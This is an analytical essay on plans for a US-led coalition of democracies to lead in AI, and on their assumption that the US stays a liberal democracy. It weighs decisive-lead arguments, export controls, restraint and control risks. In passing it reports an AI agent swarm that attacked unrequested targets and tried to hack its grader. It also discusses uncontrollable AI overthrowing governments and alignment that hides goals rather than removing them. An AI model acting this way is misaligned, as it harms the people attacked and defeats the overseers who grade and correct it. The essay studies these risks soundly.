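# AI leadership by a US-led coalition of democracies, and the assumption that the United States stays a liberal democracy

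## What the coalition strategies propose and where they came from

Since about 2020, American policy analysts, a government commission and the heads of leading AI companies have argued that the United States and its democratic allies should stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence. Their plans differ in detail, but in all of them democracies pool their advantages, keep the key inputs away from authoritarian rivals, and use the resulting lead to influence how the rest of the world gets the technology. The United States leads the coalition in each plan because it has the most capable AI companies and far more computing power than China.

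Some backers now compare AI to nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in June 2026 that all future geopolitical strategy must take shape around AI, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). If one country is to lead in such a technology, its government has to obey its own courts, or its citizens have no defense against a tool that the government controls. It also has to leave office when it loses an election and keep its word to allies who have relied on its lead instead of developing the technology themselves. The strategies rely, some more heavily than others, on the durability assumption, which is that the United States meets these conditions and will keep meeting them for as long as it is ahead.

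A liberal democracy has free elections, along with courts, a legislature and individual rights that effectively limit the executive. An electoral democracy has free elections but weaker limits. A country can therefore stop being a liberal democracy while its government still faces elections it might lose. For example, a president who wins a fair vote and then ignores court orders without consequence is governing an electoral democracy at best. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, rights or limits on the executive by an elected government. It usually involves no coup, so people can argue for years about whether it has happened.

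### Powerful AI and the chips it needs

By "powerful AI" Amodei means a system that outperforms leading human experts in most fields, works through long tasks on its own and runs in a great many copies at once. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guessed that it could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. His June 2026 essay applied the same idea to war. A government with 100 million virtual geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. The numbers are illustrative, but he means the conclusion literally: a nation even three years behind could be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

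A small lead looks so valuable because AI can also do AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. If he is right, a head start of a few months at the right moment could grow into a decisive lead, one so large that other states can neither resist the leader nor catch up. In 2024, Amodei also expected AI to speed up AI research, but he thought this would matter less because experiments, factories and institutions would not keep pace.

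A few states could control access to advanced AI through compute, the advanced chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. Compute is much harder to obtain than ideas, which leak, or a model's files, which can be copied, because only a handful of firms can make the parts. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and others in the United States sell much of the design software and some of the manufacturing machines. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the world's advanced chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Japan supplies specialized chemicals, silicon wafers and other manufacturing machines. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

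No country on that list, including the United States, can produce a leading AI chip alone. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body Congress set up to advise it, described the United States as "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for making the most advanced chips (NSCAI's *Final Report*). Together, though, these countries can keep the chips from another country. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls, which are legal limits on selling or supplying technology abroad, to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and chip-making tools. The Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on chip-making machines in 2023. So besides shared values, the allies bring the coalition factories and machines that the United States cannot do without.

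### How far ahead the United States is

A lead has a width (how far behind the rival is) and a duration (how long the leader stays in front). Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has measured both. On its capabilities index, with data to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* on November 12, 2026, put the lead at six to nine months and American compute at roughly seven times China's.

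Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap in model performance had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The two sources conflict partly because they use different units. A few points on a test can still take months to gain, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. They also disagree about who has led, since the Stanford report has the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025, while on Epoch's index no Chinese model has held it. Time and compute are the better measures for the coalition strategies, because the plans depend on who reaches a given capability first and who can then run it at scale. Even on those measures China is a close second. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a body that advises Congress, counted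 several organizations in each country competing near the edge of what AI can do.

The gap may now be widening. In late November, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) wrote that Chinese developers had relied on three American inputs: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centers just outside it, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own (a practice called distillation). That month the US government and the American labs moved against all three, and China came to depend more on its own chipmaker, Huawei. Sayem Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. These judgments were made within weeks of the new measures, so they are early. Nine months is also much less than the three years in Amodei's comparison with swordsmen, though how much a month matters depends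 on how fast the models are improving.

### From cooperation among democracies to a decisive lead

The earliest plans were modest. *Agile Alliances* (2020), from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, proposed ways for the United States to work with allies to steer AI toward liberal democratic values. Its program to "defend, network and project" contained ten initiatives and named the best partners for each. Several were uncontroversial, such as sharing weather data, funding privacy research and exchanging researchers. Another aimed to keep China dependent on imported AI chips by controlling parts of the supply chain, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the partners. China would keep buying chips, which would give the democracies leverage. The allies seemed willing. In CSET's survey of officials from more than a dozen partner countries, 80 percent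 said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI.

In October 2020 Jared Cohen, then at Google, and Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a club of twelve "techno-democracies" (Foreign Affairs' *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020)). It would be an informal group modeled on the G7, with no mutual defense agreement. Members would share information about the security of 5G networks, agree on rules for facial recognition, and back alternatives to Huawei's equipment. Cohen and Fontaine expected the members to disagree over privacy and free speech, and saw the club as a place to argue these questions out. The founding members included Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. The Netherlands, which makes chip-making machines, and Taiwan, which makes chips, were listed only as possible later additions, and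 joint controls on chip-making equipment were also left for later. This suggests that the club was not designed to control compute.

In its 2021 report, the NSCAI thought China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and that American forces could lose their technical advantage in the same period. It wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics, and it proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition to coordinate standards, research, export controls and aid. The chapter *A Favorable International Technology Order* listed democratic backsliding among the dangers, in states whose governments might be tempted to use digital tools against liberal values, though the chapter's summary named no such state. The report's executive summary said American agencies should earn public trust in their own use of AI and called for a task force on privacy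 and civil liberties.

The coalition strategies assumed that AI would confer an edge. According to a Brookings paper on the US–China competition, coalitions that gained a lasting advantage would enjoy "economic benefits and a national security edge". The Atlantic Council's *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022) called for an alliance to ensure that "the free world prevails" in advanced technologies through joint investment, action against unfair practices, and common rules.

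Two years later Aschenbrenner used nearly the same words, "The Free World Must Prevail", as a chapter title, and by then they meant something else. The chapter held that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of building it by 2027 or 2028, in an effort the essays call The Project. (As Lawfare noted that August, Aschenbrenner was also raising an investment fund on the same thesis.)

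Two more plans followed before the end of 2024. Amodei's entente strategy calls for a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in powerful AI, slow its adversaries' access to chips, and offer AI's benefits to states that join. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) proposed that the United States and a small circle of allies evaluate and counter the AI that hostile states might build. They took no position on how soon AI would match human experts in every field, but thought governments should prepare for it.

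Plans that expect AI to bring military dominance require more trust from allies than plans that expect an economic edge. If the edge is economic, an ally that loses faith in Washington can buy from someone else, hold up an agreement or subsidize its own industry, though it will be somewhat poorer for it. If AI brings military dominance, that ally may have no recourse once the lead is established. Citizens of the leading country could also lose their means of resisting its government. A government with a better telecommunications industry still needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders, but Amodei's 2026 essay warns that automated forces might not refuse an unlawful order. The character of the leading government therefore matters much more in a plan for a decisive AI lead than in a group that sets 5G standards, where it was a secondary concern.

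The 2025 and 2026 versions differ on the coalition's purpose. In 2025, OpenAI offered to help friendly governments build data centers on what it called democratic terms. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set American dominance as the goal and treated allies largely as customers for American chips and models. Amodei considers the wish to spread American technology as widely as possible a trade-policy habit left over from the internet and telecommunications. The June 2026 essay instead proposes a bloc whose members share chips and chip-making equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, reject AI-powered repression at home, and defend one another with AI, though Cohen and Fontaine had ruled out mutual defense for their club. The bloc would start with democracies, admit other states that meet its standards, and make the disadvantages of staying out clear. It would also no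 longer aim to keep China dependent on imported chips, since it would withhold both the chips and the equipment to make them.

These plans come from a small circle. The June 2026 essay thanks Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, among others, for comments on drafts. Cuéllar and Matheny had written the December 2024 plan with Philip Zelikow and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to the plan's publisher, the Hoover Institution, Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Matheny ran RAND, a large policy research organization. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Matheny had been a commissioner. A footnote in *Machines of Loving Grace* credits a forthcoming RAND paper with laying out roughly the strategy Amodei describes. Aschenbrenner is somewhat outside this circle and thanks mainly AI researchers. These ties make agreement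 among several of the plans weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently, though commenting on a draft is not endorsing it, and people who work on the same problem in Washington tend to know each other.

The circle has acknowledged that there could be trouble at home. In December 2020, two months after the article on techno-democracies, Fontaine's think tank, CNAS, published *Democracy by Design*, a report on how American technology companies should respond to repression abroad. On its first page, the report mentions both the foreign threat and "impulses toward illiberal use of technology at home", which it says could curtail individual liberties and erode an open society.

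## The argument premise by premise, and where it relies on the United States

The plans that aim at a decisive lead, chiefly Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's, depend on roughly the same argument. It has six premises:

1. Powerful AI can give one country a decisive lead over all the others.
2. The United States or China will probably get there first.
3. A lead held by an authoritarian state could be permanent and terrible.
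4. A coalition led by the United States can win the lead and hold it.
5. The coalition would use its lead with restraint.
6. The people who build the AI can keep it under control.

If all six premises are true, the democracies should get ahead in AI and stay there. The argument relies on the durability assumption mainly in premise 5. Premise 6 does not depend on it, which matters because the best-known critics of the race often have premise 6 in mind.

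### Whether AI can give a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner's main evidence, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the 1991 Gulf War. By his account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years better, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If automated researchers can compress decades of military research into a few years, a country one to three years ahead in AI could have the same kind of advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks it could even find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fired them.

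This argument requires better AI to produce better weapons designs, and those designs to become weapons in the field. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should matter so little. This is a good question, particularly because Aschenbrenner concedes that China is better than the United States at building things. A country can also win battles without getting what it wants. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for 12 years after the Gulf War, and the Taliban took back Afghanistan in 2021 from American-backed forces that were far better equipped.

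In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei replies to two versions of this doubt. The first is that nuclear deterrence will still work. He answers that powerful AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Surveillance and propaganda might even be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. The second is that defenses will keep up. He answers that only a comparably powerful AI could provide them, and that the leader may extend its lead by using each generation of AI to build the next. He admits that the attacks on deterrence may not be feasible, but says the stakes are too high to assume so. His argument is a reason to plan for a decisive lead, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

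Anthropic, Amodei's company, makes a weaker claim in *2028* (2026), a policy paper with one scenario in which the United States stays well ahead and one in which China nearly catches up. The paper describes an ongoing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won. This claim could hold even if premise 1 is false, since even a modest advantage would be worth having. But if the contest never ends, other countries can never stop worrying about how the leader behaves.

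### Why the United States or China

This premise has the best evidence of the six, because China is already a close second. Anthropic considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs working on frontier AI. China also has an advantage in electricity. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that it had built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He expected China to outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms, some of which he thought a person could explain in an hour-long phone call.

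American companies, rather than the American government, hold the lead in AI. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, ranking them below the CCP, the democracies that compete in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. The premise that "the United States gets there first" therefore does not specify who in the United States would be in charge.

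The most interesting objection is that talking about the race partly creates it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his account "performative", meaning that it helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. The essay draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that governments in the twentieth century failed to eliminate threats to all of humanity because they came to treat those threats as matters of national defense. The worry is that once American officials say superintelligence will decide who rules the world, Chinese officials have a strong reason to build it faster. Aschenbrenner's own wording gives this some support, because in 2024 he was still writing about what would happen "if and when" the CCP woke up to the technology.

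One reply is that the race is now real, even if predicting it helped cause it. Anthropic points to statements from both Beijing and Washington that treat AI as a strategic competition. I think this answers the objection as it applies to premise 2, but it doesn't show that the two governments are unable to slow down, which comes up again under premise 6.

### What an authoritarian lead would mean

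Aschenbrenner argues that robot soldiers and police programmed to obey perfectly would never desert or stage a coup, and could make a dictatorship permanent for the first time. Amodei adds that an AI able to read all of a country's electronic communications might produce a complete list of people who disagree with the government, including those who had never said so openly.

Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and so wants to keep the means of correcting mistakes. That is why he prefers democracy. It is also why permanence worries him so much, since citizens can recover from a bad government if they can replace it.

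*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, another essay on the same forum, finds it strange to infer a danger to Americans from Chinese repression. It argues that how a government treats its own citizens is an internal matter, and notes that Amodei himself names the Chinese people as the most likely victims. Amodei's answer is that AI-backed autocracy would be terrible even without conquest. Several countries with powerful AI could hold one another in check, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while each repressed its own population with no prospect of revolt.

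That may well be right, but an American lead does only a little to prevent it. The CCP could trail by a year or two and still have AI good enough to watch its own citizens. Aschenbrenner would even promise China noninterference in its affairs as part of a final settlement. Amodei, by contrast, hopes a dominant coalition could limit such abuses, and a shortage of chips would at least restrict how much surveillance China could run. Still, the lead protects people outside China much more clearly than people inside it.

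The argument about permanence also applies outside China. Obedient machines would serve an elected president who refused to leave office as well as they would a general secretary. So the more convincing premise 3 is, the more the coalition's case depends on premise 5. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both see this to some extent. Aschenbrenner writes that it will be hard for anyone to resist using such power, and Amodei ranks democracies second, after the CCP, on his list of worries.

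### Winning the lead and holding it

Anthropic's case rests mainly on compute. According to an analysis that *2028* cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. By another estimate, stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. More compute also lets a lab run more experiments, which should lead to better algorithms. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It also expects the lead to sustain itself, because the winning side would attract talented people and new allies.

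All this depends on governments enforcing the controls, and enforcement has so far been uneven. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centers, on chips they could not buy at home. The rules allowed this because they covered chip sales but not remote access. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts with later events and found the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to tighten security as AI improved, but Washington instead loosened some export controls and made commercial deals.

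Anthropic replies that these are policy failures that the government can fix, as it began to do in November 2026. But ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the whole paper's confidence, comparing it to religious faith that ignores contrary evidence. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. The compute figures are strong evidence that the coalition can win a lead, but the evidence that it can hold one is weaker, because several governments would have to keep unpopular and expensive rules in place for years. Even if the United States stayed a liberal democracy, it could abandon those rules after an election or a trade deal.

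### What restraint requires of the United States

The texts tend to state this premise without arguing for it. Aschenbrenner hopes the country can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US Constitution. A summary of *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy* says the United States was founded on liberty and the rule of law and still strives towards them. SCSP's *What Does Winning Look Like?*, from a think tank that Schmidt founded, credits the existing international order with the longest period of peace and prosperity in human history.

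A better argument is that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and after the war it did not use them to conquer anyone. This is real evidence of restraint, but it covers only four years. AI would also be very useful to a government for controlling its own citizens, while nuclear weapons are of little use for that.

"Restraint" also covers several different things, and different people rely on each of them.

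Americans rely on their government not to use AI against them, and Amodei doubts that existing law is enough to prevent it. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but he thinks the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating it. AI could then analyze the recordings to infer which citizens are loyal.

Other countries rely on the United States not to attack or coerce them. Amodei's entente would have overwhelming military superiority, and neighbors can't tell how a country will use its army from the fact that it holds elections. A commenter on Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against the entente strategy, remarked that people far from both the United States and China are more likely to experience American bombs than Chinese ones.

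Third, the plans rely on American promises to share access and benefits, which they use to win supporters. Amodei compared his offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner would offer even China a share of the benefits once it was clear that China had lost. A country that accepts such an offer gives something up now, perhaps its own AI program or its freedom to sell chip-making machines, in return for benefits that future American governments would have to deliver.

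The United States also needs the standing to set rules for others. Aschenbrenner wants it to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. Amodei wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some large-scale AI surveillance as a crime against humanity. If the United States broke its own rules, other governments might still obey it, but only because they had to.

Finally, everyone relies on American elections and courts to remove or stop bad leaders. If that works, the other failures are at least temporary. There is recent evidence that elections still shift power: Democrats won the midterms and will take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But the president remains in office, and Stanton expects that the White House may be unreceptive to any AI bill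 they pass. One election is also weak evidence about the courts, and the ratings of American democracy as a whole have to be considered separately.

The United States can be reliable in one of these ways and not in another. Suppose Americans hold a fair election and choose a president who promised to stop supplying AI to allies who "don't pay their way", and who then does so. The courts work, nobody spies on the opposition, and the voters can change their minds four years later. The United States is still a liberal democracy by any reasonable definition, but its allies have lost what an earlier government promised them. Anthropic hopes for a lead of only one to two years, so an ally that had given up its own AI program might not be able to wait four years for the next election.

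A government might also do the reverse, honoring every agreement with its allies while using AI to track its critics at home, and the allies might choose to ignore it. Standing can fail even if Washington behaves well, because other countries had no vote on the rules. Even if the durability assumption holds, then, allies have less assurance than American citizens do, because they also need the United States to keep its promises when its voters would prefer to break them.

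The strongest objection to premise 5 comes from premise 3. If power on this scale would tempt anyone, and machines would let leaders act without other people's cooperation, then good institutions are under the most strain when the coalition needs them. Defenders can reply that the American system was designed to withstand untrustworthy leaders by dividing power among Congress, the courts and the states. They can also say that the United States remains the lesser evil. But the first reply assumes that the division of power survives the technology, which is the point in dispute.

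### How long the restraint has to last

Nearly all the numbers in these plans measure the size of the lead. When Anthropic writes of a 12 to 24 month lead, it means that China would not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Aschenbrenner likewise compares a two-year lead with a two-month one. These figures don't show how many years allies would have to trust the United States, which depends on how long the lead lasts. A country could stay six months ahead for 30 years, or be three years ahead and lose its lead within five years.

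The texts give much less attention to how long the coalition's advantage would last, though they imply that it would be long. Aschenbrenner writes about whether freedom can survive "for the next century and beyond". Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that the advantage might be temporary, but hoped it would lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

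Let *h* be the chance that the United States stops being reliable in any one year, given that it was reliable until then. If *h* is the same every year, the chance that the United States stays reliable for *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | No breakdown in 5 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |

The 2% and 5% are illustrations, not estimates. The table shows that a risk most people would accept for five years can grow to nearly 50% over 30. A plan that needs American restraint only through a short, dangerous transition therefore assumes much less than one that needs it for a generation.

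The result also depends on what counts as a breakdown. If each of the five forms of reliance independently had a 1% chance of failing each year, and any one failure would wreck the plan, the combined yearly risk would be 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. The chance of getting through 30 years without a failure would be about 22%. But the failures would probably be correlated, since a president who ignores judges is also more likely to ignore treaties, and this correlation would bring the combined yearly risk closer to 1%.

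A constant rate leaves out a good deal:

- The risk can change over time. It might fall after a country survives a crisis and strengthens its laws, or rise if AI itself makes it easier to seize power.
- Nobody knows the rate. If 2% and 5% are equally likely, the chance of 30 good years is the average of 55% and 21%, about 38%. Using the middle rate of 3.5% gives only 34%.
- Countries recover. The formula treats a breakdown as total and final, but backsliding is usually partial, and voters sometimes reverse it. Premise 3 is a reason to fear that AI would make recovery harder.
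- The damage depends on the width of the lead. If the United States became unreliable while three months ahead, its allies and rivals could still do something about it. At three years ahead they might not be able to.

The coalition strategies call for a wide lead because it would give developers time to make AI safe, but a wider lead also increases the harm if the United States does not stay a liberal democracy.

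### Whether anyone can control the AI

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on that extra time. He thinks developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period, or use a large share of their compute for safety research. They could do either with a two-year lead, but would have "no margin at all for safety" if the lead were only two months.

Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks the entente strategy is self-defeating, and *The Hopium Wars*, which he published in October 2024, calls it a delusion. He argues that if the West scales up AI as fast as it can, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. They would be racing towards AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. He believes people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it.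 He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either one builds AGI.

Most of the argument depends on the claim about control. Tegmark's group had worked on AI safety since 2017, and he considered it highly unlikely that anyone would find a solution in time. He argued that most of what companies called alignment trained a model not to say bad things, but did not train it not to want them, and he compared this to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model combined with long-term memory, software tools and other programs, and thought research on controlling such combinations had hardly begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan.

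Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Countries would develop it at full speed, subject to national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines must already show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Tegmark thinks this could begin without a treaty. He argues that neither the US government nor the CCP has an interest in letting one of its own country's companies build something that overthrows it. Each would therefore ban uncontrollable AI at home for its own sake, and the two could then press other countries to follow.

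None of this depends on the United States becoming less democratic. Even if it had flawless elections, independent courts and a perfect record with its allies, an AI that nobody can control would still overthrow its government. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a controlled AI is worth 100 in the hands of a perfect democracy and 20 in the hands of the CCP, and loss of control is worth 0. Suppose also that China will build AGI whatever the United States does, with a 30% chance of losing control. Standing aside then has an expected value of 0.7 × 20, or 14. If the United States races and wins, with a chance *p* of losing control, the expected value is (1 − *p*) × 100. Racing is the better choice unless *p* is above 86%.

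Suppose Tegmark is right that China would also hold back, and that a world with tool AI is worth 80. Racing then makes sense only if *p* is below 20%. In both cases, a high enough risk of losing control makes racing the wrong choice, however good the American government is. A worse government lowers the threshold. For example, if China builds regardless and an American lead is worth 35 instead of 100, racing is no better than standing aside once *p* reaches 60%.

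One objection in the discussion under Tegmark's essay was that people who support the AI race may fear permanent dictatorship more than loss of control. Another commenter wrote that the chance of permanent authoritarianism equals its chance if humans keep control of AI, multiplied by the chance that they do keep control. So two people can agree completely about what the CCP would do with powerful AI and still disagree about racing, because one of them expects humans to lose control of it first. Tegmark answered that even someone who fears dictatorship more shouldn't build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He added that the United States and China could keep improving their controllable tools and deterring each other as they do now.

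A harder problem is that China might build AGI anyway. Leaders in either country might accept some chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was certain defeat, and they could adopt strict standards for consumer products while continuing a secret military program. Tegmark's reply was that they would not take that chance if they understood the risk. That is probably true if the risk is close to 100%. At 10% or 20%, with each side unsure what the other is doing, I don't think self-interest is enough to stop them, and the two governments would need some way to check on each other.

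Commenters also complained that defining tool AI as controllable assumes the control problem is already solved. It is easy to show that people can control a program that predicts protein shapes, but much less clear that they can control a general assistant, which is what most customers want. Tegmark would put the burden of proof on the companies, as regulators do with drugs. This is a reasonable rule, but much of today's AI might not qualify as tool AI under it. Tegmark has since described a camp in AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because its members think someone will build it anyway and want their own side to be the one that does.

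In September 2026 Amodei, one of the main proponents of the entente strategy, moved part of the way towards him. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, but not to halt training. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

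People on both sides saw a tension between slowing AI development and racing China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argued that the plan would benefit China. Bauschard asked why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to use an AI dialogue planned for that month to discuss safety concerns and share research.

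Amodei believes the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. He hopes the slowdown would give an extra year or two before models become dangerously capable. If the democracies had the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants by 2028, they could just about slow down that much on their own without falling behind. Their current lead is only six to nine months, so they would fall behind unless China slowed down too or the new controls held it back.

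## Aschenbrenner's case that "the free world must prevail"

Leopold Aschenbrenner was 22 when he published the series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He had spent about a year there on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2025) described the series as a manifesto that went viral. His strategy requires more trust in Washington than any other coalition strategy, because he wants the US government to take charge of building superintelligence.

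### From a decisive weapon to a government project

Besides the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner cites Hernán Cortés as evidence that superintelligence will be a decisive weapon. In the early 1500s, Cortés and about 500 Spaniards conquered an Aztec empire of several million people. Their technology was better but hardly godlike, and Aschenbrenner thinks they also needed cunning strategy and diplomacy to win. He argues that a superintelligence might likewise win through hacking, persuasion and money before anyone had built a robot army. But smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped Cortés, so the conquest shows little about what a technological edge can do alone.

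Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty limiting superintelligence is unlikely to hold if a lead of a few months could be decisive. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released with the essays, he compares such a treaty to nuclear disarmament. Two countries that have cut their arsenals from 60,000 nuclear weapons to 10,000 can tolerate some cheating, since each can still destroy the other. If both have cut to zero, one hidden bomb upsets the balance. He thinks an agreement to hold back superintelligence would be as fragile as an agreement to cut to zero, because a country that secretly raced ahead for three months could win outright.

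Patel replied that cheating should be easier to catch because satellites can see a giant data center, while a submarine can hide. Aschenbrenner answered that an exposed data center is also a tempting target for whichever side is losing. Patel's point weakens the case against treaties, but a treaty that depends on the threat of missile strikes would be almost as tense as a race.

Aschenbrenner more or less rules out a treaty, so he relies on a two-year lead to leave time for safety work. In *IV. The Project*, he argues that only the government can secure that lead. Companies, he says, can't stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and because they compete with one another, none would want to pause for safety while a rival kept going. He also thinks it would be mad to leave such a weapon to a chief executive: "Imagine if Elon Musk had final command of the nuclear arsenal."

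Aschenbrenner predicts that the mood in Washington will turn somber around 2026 or 2027. The labs will then "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. By 2027 or 2028, a few hundred researchers will be working in a secure location. The government wouldn't have to own the labs. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and points out that it would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since the government never lets a company possess a finished nuclear weapon.

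Allies would join in two tiers. The UK, Japan, South Korea and NATO members would help build superintelligence under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that secret pact, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it on each other, or on anyone else without both countries' consent. A larger group, which could include dictatorships, would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not use it to attack them. In return, these countries would agree not to build their own.

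### What he says about abuse by the American state

Aschenbrenner expects readers to worry about who will be president. After listing the reasons for government control, he adds in parentheses, "Yes, regardless of the Administration."

His defense of this takes up one paragraph of *The Project*. He calls it Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lasting institutions over newly designed ones. He writes that American courts, laws and norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders, "have withstood the test of hundreds of years", while the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He seems to mean November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. As Dubach recounts, about 700 employees then threatened to resign, and the board took Altman back within five days.

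The figure of 200 years comes from the interview, not the chapter. Patel said that the most likely president in 2025 was Donald Trump, and that a government project would give him the same means of staging a coup that Aschenbrenner feared a company head would have. Aschenbrenner replied that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". When Patel objected that they had almost broken several times, Aschenbrenner said, "They've held up."

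He discusses safeguards only briefly. Congress would have to be involved, partly because it controls the money. In a footnote, he points out that Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time. The allies in the inner tier would act as a further check. Once the danger had passed, companies would be free to develop civilian uses, while the government kept the military ones. In the interview he also mentioned the courts and the First Amendment.

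In a separate chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner calls for monitoring that would catch a rogue employee who used the AI without permission, but he proposes nothing similar for the person in charge. The only item on his list that deals directly with a president who gives an illegal order is a general who refuses it. He acknowledges that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the checks and balances will work or what a sane chain of command looks like.

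### Why the checks have held so far

The historical record is reassuring if nothing in it counts as a breakdown of democracy. The Constitution took effect in 1789, so by 2024 it had lasted 235 years. A statistician's rule of thumb (three divided by the number of years) then gives 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below about 1.3%. At that rate, the chance of another 30 years without a breakdown is 68%, and at a third of that rate it is 88%. The estimated risk is higher if we count the Civil War as a breakdown, or the decades in which Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting.

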